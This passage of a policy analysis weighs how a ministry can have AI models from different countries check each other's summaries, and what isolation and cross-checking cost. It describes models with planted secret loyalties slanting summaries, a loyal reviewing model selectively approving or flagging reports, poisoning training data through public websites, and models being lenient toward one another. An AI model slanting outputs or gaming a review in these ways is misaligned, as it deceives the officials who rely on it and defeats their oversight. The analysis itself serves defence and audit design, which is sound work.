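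Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged from the start that the experiment was limited, since it covered one small program and most of the students had little professional experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to coding agents running American models and Alibaba's Qwen, and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They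 were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they found the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line.

Using a different company's agent did not eliminate shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. Ron and colleagues did not compare American models with Chinese ones as groups, so their results cannot show whether switching to a model from the other country helps more than switching agents.

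Voting still reduced failures. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer on each test. Average failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting can correct for one very bad program, but not for a mistake that two programs in the group share.

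A state that needs failures to be extremely rare can't establish independence by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about software on which lives depend. The ministry would have to check about three million summaries, and find no joint failure, before it could be 95 per cent confident that its two models fail together less than once in a million. At its present volume, that would take two and a half years, and one of the models would probably change in the meantime.

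### Difficult reports or shared blind spots

Two models that are otherwise dissimilar can fail together simply because they find the same tasks difficult. Suppose half of the ministry's reports are easy and both models always summarise them correctly, while on the other half each model fails independently at random half the time. Each is wrong on 25 per cent of all reports, so multiplying these rates would predict joint failures on 6.25 per cent. They actually fail together on 12.5 per cent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.33, entirely because of the difference in difficulty between the reports.

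In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the studies of correlated errors, including the one by Kim and colleagues, with whom Garg also worked. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

But difficulty is hard to measure, because researchers infer it from how many models fail. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which would be expected to make similar errors, the models appeared almost unrelated because the analysis attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The resemblance reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount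 of agreement. The amount of "monoculture" therefore depends on what the analyst counts as normal agreement and which models are in the sample, so their results do not show that the leaderboard models are independent.

Part of this dispute does not matter to someone who has to rely on the system. Knight and Leveson had already observed that what matters in operation is that programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. An analyst who receives a distorted summary is no better off if the report was hard for every model. The ministry should therefore use the raw rate of joint failures to estimate how many faults will get through.

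When both models miss a fault, the ministry's response should depend on the cause. If they missed it because the report is hard, replacing the French reviewer with a Korean one will achieve little, and the report needs a human reader. If they missed it because both learned the same mistake from the same websites, a reviewer with different training might catch it.

The ministry can look for such a reviewer without access to anyone's training data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that models from different providers do not necessarily behave independently, and propose a measure based on file compression. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. Texts compress better together when they share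 patterns. They repeated the test on scrambled copies of the answers to remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

Pairs of models that differed more on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure in the same way. The relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou have not shown that choosing reviewers by this measure improves a review. The ministry could use the measure to shorten a list of candidates, but it should still test the finalists on its own summaries.

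### Why a planted loyalty should be different

Honest errors overlap because nobody has to do anything to cause the overlap. A shared loyalty takes deliberate work at more than one developer, and this is the best reason to expect a foreign model to expose one. The argument has four premises:

1. A model has a secret loyalty only if some principal succeeded in planting it.
2. One principal is unlikely to succeed at every developer.
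3. A model that lacks the loyalty will do the same work differently where the principal's interests are at stake.
4. The reviewing model, or a person comparing the results, will notice the difference.

If all four hold, a buyer can have competing models check one another and investigate where they differ. The two recognised exceptions are that one actor might reach all the developers, or that one developer might pull so far ahead that no competitor can check its model.

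A single state could plausibly compromise several developers, because the ability that gets it into one company may also get it into others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some intelligence service is able to plant loyalties at leading developers, and that if it is able, it has an even chance of success at each. Any one developer then has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. If the cases were independent, the chance that two given developers were both compromised would be 0.25 per cent. Because both cases depend on whether the service has this ability, the chance is 2.5 per cent, ten times as high.

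The developer's country matters in its own right when the danger is a model's loyalty to a government, because a government has a simpler way to influence developers on its own territory, where it can compel or persuade them. Pairing Claude with GPT therefore gives little protection against loyalty to the US government, as does pairing Qwen with Kimi against loyalty to the Chinese government.

The other exception matters most to states that cannot obtain the best models. If the American drafting model is much stronger than the French reviewing model, the reviewer may fail to follow the reasoning behind a subtle recommendation, or object to correct work. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model that judged others by its own answers overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones because it marked down correct answers to questions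 it had got wrong. The gap in ability is more serious for strategic advice, where there may be no source to check against, than for summaries, which even a fairly weak model can compare with the source to see that a paragraph is missing.

A state could also plant the same behaviour in models from two developers without infiltrating either company. It could use Pliny the Liberator's method of posting text on public websites, with the aim of producing that behaviour in every model trained on the text. The state would have less control than someone inside a company, because each developer filters its data differently, but it would not have to get past each developer's security.

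Models from different countries could also share a flaw if one was trained on the other's outputs. If a Chinese developer trained on examples from a compromised American model, the Chinese model might acquire some of the same slant. Inkling's use of Kimi K2.5 shows that such training already crosses borders. There is no evidence that a loyalty has spread this way in practice. Still, when the ministry chooses a reviewer, it should ask both developers whether either trained on the other's outputs.

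Two models can even agree because they serve different principals who want the same thing. If the ministry asks which country's submarines to buy, an American model loyal to Washington and a Chinese model loyal to Beijing might both find reasons to reject the French bid. Their agreement would look like strong evidence against the bid, since the two governments agree on so little.

The weakest premise is that someone will notice the difference. A loyal model can slant a summary without omitting a ship or inventing a fact. It can put a reassuring sentence first, call an incursion a "deviation", or list the principal's preferred option at the top. A reviewer looking for errors would find nothing definite to flag in any of these summaries.

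Such a slant may still show up across many outputs. Suppose the American model opens with the reassuring fact in 60 per cent of 400 summaries about one state, and the French model does so in 50 per cent of 400 comparable summaries. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. The ministry should therefore compare the two models' outputs over months as well as checking individual summaries. This could show that the models differ, but not which of them is slanted. It would also miss a loyalty that affects only a single important decision.

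### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's second one

In one case from computer security, a second, independently made tool does expose a hidden attack. A compiler is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the program that checks users' logins. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and copied both tricks into that version. Thompson could then delete the attack from the source code, so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the old one would still carry the attack.

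In 2005, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a defence he called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin. This produces a new compiler. Its machine code differs from the suspect compiler's because a different tool made it, but it should behave exactly as the source code prescribes. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, and the tester has reproduced the conditions in which it was built, the result will match it bit for bit. If they don't match, the tester has to find out why.

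The second compiler could be untrustworthy, and even contain an attack of its own, as long as the attack does not affect this compilation in the same way as one in the first compiler. Wheeler's method therefore relies on much the same assumption as using a French model to check an American one, which is that nobody has planted a matching fault in both.

In Wheeler's method, the source code and build conditions determine exactly one correct result, so a single wrong bit is a reason to investigate. But a report about a naval incident has no single correct summary. Two honest models will summarize it differently, and someone has to judge whether the differences matter, so a loyal model's distortions can be mistaken for ordinary variation.

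The ministry also cannot easily apply Wheeler's test to the model itself. The equivalent test would require a second organisation to repeat the training from the original data and code and obtain identical weights. But developers rarely publish all their data, training a large model is expensive, and small differences in how computers round numbers can change the resulting weights.

### Unintended misalignment

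Nobody directs misalignment, so the argument about one actor reaching several companies does not apply to it. Whether training gives a model unintended aims may depend mostly on how hard they are to avoid with present methods, and that difficulty is much the same in California and Hangzhou. Developers will all fail if avoiding these aims is very hard and all succeed if it is easy. One developer's safe model would be a dependable check on another's unsafe model only if avoiding them is hard but possible, because only then would some developers succeed and others fail.

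This reasoning covers whether models are misaligned but not how they would behave. Two misaligned models could have different unintended aims, and each might still report the other's faults. A model also doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to notice a missing paragraph. But the ministry could not count on either possibility, since nobody knows what aims the models would have. Models may also be lenient towards other models, whatever country they come from.

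A foreign reviewer therefore offers no special protection here. The ministry would gain more from limiting what either model is allowed to do and from ordinary safeguards, such as tests that a program must pass, because these do not depend on any model's aims.

### The reviewing model's own loyalty

A ministry that adds a Chinese model as a reviewer because it distrusts its American drafting model now depends on two foreign developers. Even on a closed network, the reviewer reads every report it checks, so it has the information it would need to treat some reports differently from others.

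A loyal reviewer could approve distortions that suit its principal. Suppose it catches 40 per cent of other distortions but none that make China's navy look less threatening. If such distortions were 5 per cent of the total, its overall detection rate would fall from 40 to 38 per cent, which the ministry would be unlikely to notice.

The reviewer could also block selectively, by flagging a true but unwelcome summary for "unsupported claims" so that it waits two days for an adjudicator. Fifty malicious flags a month would not stand out among 4,975 false alarms. If the ministry lets the drafting model rewrite every flagged summary, the reviewer gains a third power, because it can change the wording of reports by repeatedly flagging phrases it is biased against. A person should therefore approve any rewrite on a politically sensitive subject.

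The ministry can test for all of this by varying which country a planted distortion favours. Staff could prepare 200 summaries with an omission that favours China and 200 with a similar omission that favours India. If the reviewer caught 25 per cent of the pro-China omissions and 40 per cent of the pro-India ones, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Staff should run the same comparison on sound summaries to see whether the reviewer's false alarms favour one country.

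Some disagreements between drafting and reviewing models don't involve a fault. One model may call an island "occupied" and the other "administered". Given an unclear report of a collision at sea, one may describe it as a ramming and the other as an accident. An answer key can't settle who is right, because the governments concerned don't agree either. Treating the American wording as correct and flagging the Chinese wording as an error, or the reverse, would build one state's position into the test.

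The ministry would do better to write down its own terms for disputed places and events, give them to both models, and require summaries to attribute contested claims to whoever made them. The reviewer then checks whether the summary followed those rules. Where the report does not settle the facts, the analyst should see both descriptions.

Choosing a reviewer from an uninvolved country helps with particular subjects. A French model may be a reasonable reviewer for reports about the South China Sea, although France also has territory and forces in the Pacific. It may be a poor reviewer for reports about French policy in West Africa. No country's developer is neutral on everything, so if the ministry can run more than one reviewer, it may want to choose between them by subject.

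### Loyalty to one's own government

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, explains why a state that builds its own model to avoid these risks still needs a foreign check. A government has good reason to look for loyalties in a model to its enemies or to an AI company, but its officials have little reason to look for a loyalty to themselves.

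According to the commentary, every US institution now able to evaluate the leading models for such faults is in the executive branch. That branch also awards large contracts to the developers, licenses exports of the chips they use and enforces competition law against them. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may learn what they like and train its model accordingly, even if no one orders it to plant a loyalty.

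This is an argument about incentives, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports no case of it happening. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer sometimes refuses its own government and can face serious consequences for refusing.

The problem could be worse in smaller states. If a government paid for its country's only large model and appointed the head of the company that trained it, there would be no other large domestic model to compare it with. The same government would be responsible for testing the model, even though it would benefit if the model described the government's failures a little more gently than those of its rivals.

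The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator outside the executive, either in the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. Other countries could give the task to a parliamentary auditor. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because parliaments have governing majorities and testers with deep access to a model may also be able to influence it. Publishing the tests where possible would let outsiders repeat them.

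A foreign model can help detect political bias in a domestic one, because its developer has no particular reason to flatter the ministry's current leaders. An auditor could have the domestic model and two foreign ones summarise the same reports about the government and the opposition, then swap the parties' names and see which models' summaries change. The foreign models may have their own slants, but their developers are unlikely to have trained them to protect the same leaders.

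## What isolation and cross-checking cost

For a ministry that handles 100,000 reports a month, the AI models are the cheapest part of either isolation or cross-checking. Most of the money goes to the staff who check flags and maintain the isolated machines.

### A month's bill

Developers charge for hosted models by the token, which averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Suppose each of the ministry's reports is 10,000 tokens long and the model writes a 1,000-token summary of each. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so each summary costs 6 cents.

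The French reviewing model reads the report and the summary, then writes about 500 tokens of findings. heise's *Mistral AI* lists prices of $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens for Mistral Medium 3.5, so a review costs about 2 cents. At the recall and false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the model raises 5,175 flags a month. Suppose an adjudicator spends 15 minutes on each flag and costs the ministry $60 an hour.

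| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 100,000 × (10,000 tokens read + 1,000 written) | $6,000 |
| Review | 100,000 × (11,000 tokens read + 500 written) | $2,025 |
| Adjudication | 5,175 flags × 15 minutes × $60 an hour | $77,625 |
| Total | | $85,650 |

Adjudication takes up nine-tenths of the budget and the working time of eight or nine people. The 15 minutes a flag and $60 an hour are assumptions, but even at five minutes and $40, adjudication would still cost more than twice as much as both models together.

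The table leaves out the tokens in the models' reasoning traces, which developers usually bill as output. If each model wrote 3,000 reasoning tokens per report, drafting would cost $12,000 and review about $4,300. Token counts also vary by language, so the ministry should measure them on its own reports.

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which would reduce the cost of drafting to $3,000. It charges 10 per cent extra to keep processing inside the United States, but that doesn't help a ministry that wants its data kept in its own country. In September 2025, American agencies could use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for $1 per agency for a year, far below list price, according to FedScoop's *Meta offers Llama AI models to government for free in GSA deal*. OpenAI said that agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or lose access when the year ended, so a ministry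 offered a similar deal should budget for the second year at full price.

Because people cost far more than tokens, the ministry should not economise on the reviewing model. Each percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds 995 flags, or about $15,000 a month. A reviewing model priced like Opus 5.5 would cost $3,375 a month more than the French one, but lowering the false-alarm rate by a quarter of a point would save more than that.

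### Paying for a closed network

A closed network replaces the charge per token with fixed costs. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters and that every example in its documentation uses eight graphics chips. The Chinese open-weight model that the ministry is considering is about the same size.

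Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips together have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a trillion parameters at one byte each. The ministry would have to compress the model or buy newer chips. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight newer chips, has about 1,400 gigabytes and starts at $300,000, according to the hardware advice site CraftRigs. The site is a weak source for a government budget, and a supplier could quote a much higher price.

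The drafting and review models each need their own server because they would not fit together in one server's memory. The table spreads the purchase price of the servers over four years. It assumes four staff at $60 an hour, electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, and six months' work by two people for accreditation, the formal approval a system needs before it may hold classified material.

| Item | Monthly cost |
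|---|---|
| Two servers | $12,500 |
| Electricity | $3,000 |
| Four staff | $38,400 |
| Accreditation | $2,400 |
| Total | $56,300 |

The hosted models cost about $8,000 for the same work, so isolation adds roughly $48,000 a month. The adjudicators cost the same either way.

Much of this money is spent on machines that sit idle. The drafting server should be able to read 10,000 tokens a second and write 1,000 when it handles many requests at once. At that rate, it finishes the month's summaries in about 56 hours and is idle for more than nine-tenths of the month. If its analysts can wait until morning for the reviewed summaries, the ministry could use one server instead of two, running the drafting model by day and the reviewing model at night.

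Sharing the network with two other ministries would cut each ministry's bill to about $19,000 if no extra staff were needed. Mistral's licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service, so the ministry should ask whether sharing the model with other ministries counts. Accreditation can be shared too. FedScoop reports that Amazon obtained federal authorisations in 2025 for using Meta's models in high-sensitivity government systems, so agencies did not each have to start the process from scratch.

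A state is unlikely to save money by running its own models. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* calculates that renting a cluster of chips becomes cheaper than using GPT-6 or Claude Opus 4.8 at between 16 million and 108 million tokens a day. The ministry's drafting uses about 37 million, but the cost of cleared staff and accreditation would raise the volume it needs to break even. Spheron and Thunder Compute both find that Mistral's hosted service is usually cheaper than a rented cluster, although both companies rent out chips and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

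Renting is still useful for a trial. Thunder Compute charges $23.12 an hour for eight H100s, so a week of testing a compressed model on public documents would cost the ministry less than $4,000, before it spends $300,000 on a server. An even cheaper option for a single office is Meta's 816-billion-parameter model, which can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. These computers would suit an analyst with a few documents better than a queue of 100,000 reports.

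### The price of late updates

Security fixes reach a closed network late, and the delay has become more dangerous. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used public fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

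An attacker still has to get such an attack onto the closed network, for instance inside a document that staff bring in. But if the ministry installs fixes once a quarter, the attacker has up to three months to do so. Each update costs about $1,900 if it takes two people two days, so updating monthly instead of quarterly would add about $15,000 a year, which is small compared with the rest of the budget.

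New models arrive late too. Suppose an open-weight model is six months behind the best closed ones when it comes out, the ministry takes three months to test and approve it, and then keeps it for a year. By the end of that year, the analysts are using a model 21 months behind.

### Excluding American models

The permitted models would lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. For each day since January, it took the leading open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

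The six-month figure is probably better for planning. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models. The study compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the strongest open-weight models in it were Chinese.

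CAISI reached a similar result in July, when it judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. The gap depended heavily on the type of task.

| CAISI's test | Public or private | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School competition mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
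| Repairing faults in real software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 at science and mathematics but fell far behind on the private programming test. Z.ai had put the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on that test. The result fits Epoch's warning, though GLM-5.2 could have done worse on a single private test for some other reason. CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the capability tests, so paying customers may get less from those models, especially in security work.

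The lag in cybersecurity is similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch's October estimate, based on GLM-5.3, was six to seven months. A lag of a few months can make a large difference in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5.

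*Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, the German edition of Artificial Analysis' independent model-testing site, has newer figures for office work. In early November, GLM-5.3 scored 47 on strategy and operations and 36 on law, compared with 61 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 58 and 49. The ministry would need to check whether it can download Kimi, since a hosted Chinese model would bring back the disclosure problem.

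For summaries, I would expect the loss to be tolerable.

A model that matches last winter's best is still good enough for deciding whether a paragraph about ship movements belongs in a summary. A ministry that writes a lot of software or defends networks would lose more by using such a model.

If a state excludes American models only because it fears another suspension like the one in June, it could exempt local copies of open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Spark, which the US government can't switch off once they are downloaded. The Czech warning exempts local copies of DeepSeek in the same way.

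### Excluding Chinese models

A state that excludes Chinese models loses access to the cheapest ones. According to Willison, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 14 cents per million tokens read and 27 cents per million written in August 2026. The table shows what the ministry would pay for a month's summaries with that model and with permitted substitutes. The price of Mistral Large 3 comes from Spheron.

| Model | Developer's country | Price per million tokens, read / written | 100,000 summaries |
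|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | $0.14 / $0.27 | $167 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | $0.50 / $1.50 | $650 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | $1.50 / $7.50 | $2,250 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | United States | $2 / $10 | $3,000 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 costs 13 times as much as DeepSeek's model, but the difference is only about $2,100 a month, or what the ministry spends to adjudicate 140 flags. The ratio would matter to a state running a public helpline for millions of people, or to programmers whose coding agents repeatedly read the same large program.

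On a closed network, the state doesn't pay per token, but it gives up some model quality. Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's main index, but its own documentation places Chinese open-weight models ahead of Large 4. Muse Spark may be a closer substitute for the Chinese models. The hosted version that Meta released in April scored 155 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from the same month, scored 152. The uncertainty ranges overlap, the downloadable version may differ from the hosted one, and Chinese developers have released stronger models since.

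A state that excludes both countries' models is left with Mistral and a few smaller developers, and it pays both penalties.

### What a second supplier exposes

Cross-checking with a hosted model also weakens security, because the ministry has to send every report to a second company. Reviewing only the 2,000 high-stakes summaries reduces the number of reports sent, but those are the reports the ministry would least want the company to have.

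The ministry can avoid this by running the reviewer itself. If it already has a closed network, a second server adds about $7,750 a month in hardware and electricity, compared with $2,025 for the hosted reviewer. For a defence ministry, the extra $5,700 is easy to justify. A ministry without a closed network would have to build one first and pay most of the $56,300.

A second model also gives attackers more software to target, including its serving program, the code that passes reports between the models, and the screen where adjudicators read both models' output. Each of these needs security fixes, and Epoch's Firefox experiment shows how cheaply an attacker can exploit a flaw when the fix is late. The code that connects the models needs the most care because it handles every report and summary, and an intruder who controlled it could change a summary after the review.

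### Cheaper ways to catch the same faults

Before paying for a foreign reviewer, the ministry should work out how much it would pay for each distorted summary caught. A person needs perhaps 40 minutes, at a cost of $40, to read a full report and compare it with its summary. The table assumes that the person misses nothing, that all reviewing models cost the same as the French one, and that 0.5 per cent of summaries are distorted.

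| Check | Monthly cost | Distorted summaries caught | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reviews everything; people check every flag | $79,650 | 200 | $400 |
| Three models review everything; people check flags that at least two raise | $19,500 | 176 | $110 |
| One model reviews the 2,000 high-stakes summaries; people check every flag | $1,600 | 4 | $400 |
| People read the 2,000 high-stakes reports in full | $80,000 | 10 | $8,000 |

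Two extra reviewers cost about $4,000 and save $64,000 of adjudicators' time, provided the models' errors are independent. The errors won't be entirely independent, and if all three models made exactly the same ones, the bill would be about $84,000. The ministry can run a month's trial to measure how much the errors overlap.

Human reading looks expensive by this measure, but it catches faults that every model misses, and the ministry needs some of it to learn how often summaries are distorted. Checking 400 random summaries a month costs $16,000 and would find about two distorted ones. A year of these checks would give a usable estimate of the rate.

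A conventional scanner is the obvious first check for code, since it applies fixed rules, works offline, and is free if open-source. It has no loyalties, as a model might, but its rules can be incomplete. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that scanners miss a good deal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco, an American network company, has released Antares, a set of specialised open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The ministry could run them locally alongside the scanner.

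Using a second domestic developer, where one exists, keeps the reports under the state's own law. Its model may be good enough even if it is much weaker than the American one, because it only has to compare a summary with its source. The ministry can test this with 200 distorted summaries, which cost about $4,000 in staff time to prepare at 20 minutes each. Using two domestic developers does not guard against loyalty to their own government.

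Restricting what the model is used for is sometimes free and sometimes very expensive. Removing its permission to search the archive or write files adds no fees and limits the damage from any fault. If the ministry stops using it on sensitive subjects, people have to do the work instead. If 1,000 reports a month concerned disputes involving the United States, and an analyst needed an hour to summarise each, the ministry would pay $60,000 a month for analysts to do this instead of the American model. Having people check the model's summaries of those reports in full would cost $40,000.

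### Training a national model

The computing for a single training run of Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model released in January 2026, would cost around $12 million, less than people often suppose. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that takes about 4 million chip-hours, for which Thunder Compute charges $2.89 each.

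That amount would pay for one successful training run by people who already know how to do it. It doesn't cover salaries, data, failed experiments or much of the work of turning the result into an assistant. The model would also soon be outdated. Moonshot replaced K2.5 with the stronger K2.6 within three months.

Mistral's finances are a better guide to what keeping up requires. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to news.at, and is borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris, according to heise. These sums pay for a whole business, not just training, but a state that wants a current model every year needs most of what such a business has. Even with this funding, Mistral ranks its best open-weight model behind the Chinese ones.

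Even a national developer may have foreign shareholders. Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company, led the September funding round of Mistral, a French developer. A state can avoid foreign shareholders by paying for its own model outright, but it would then be the developer's only important customer. It would still need someone else's model to check whether the developer had trained the state's model to please the government.
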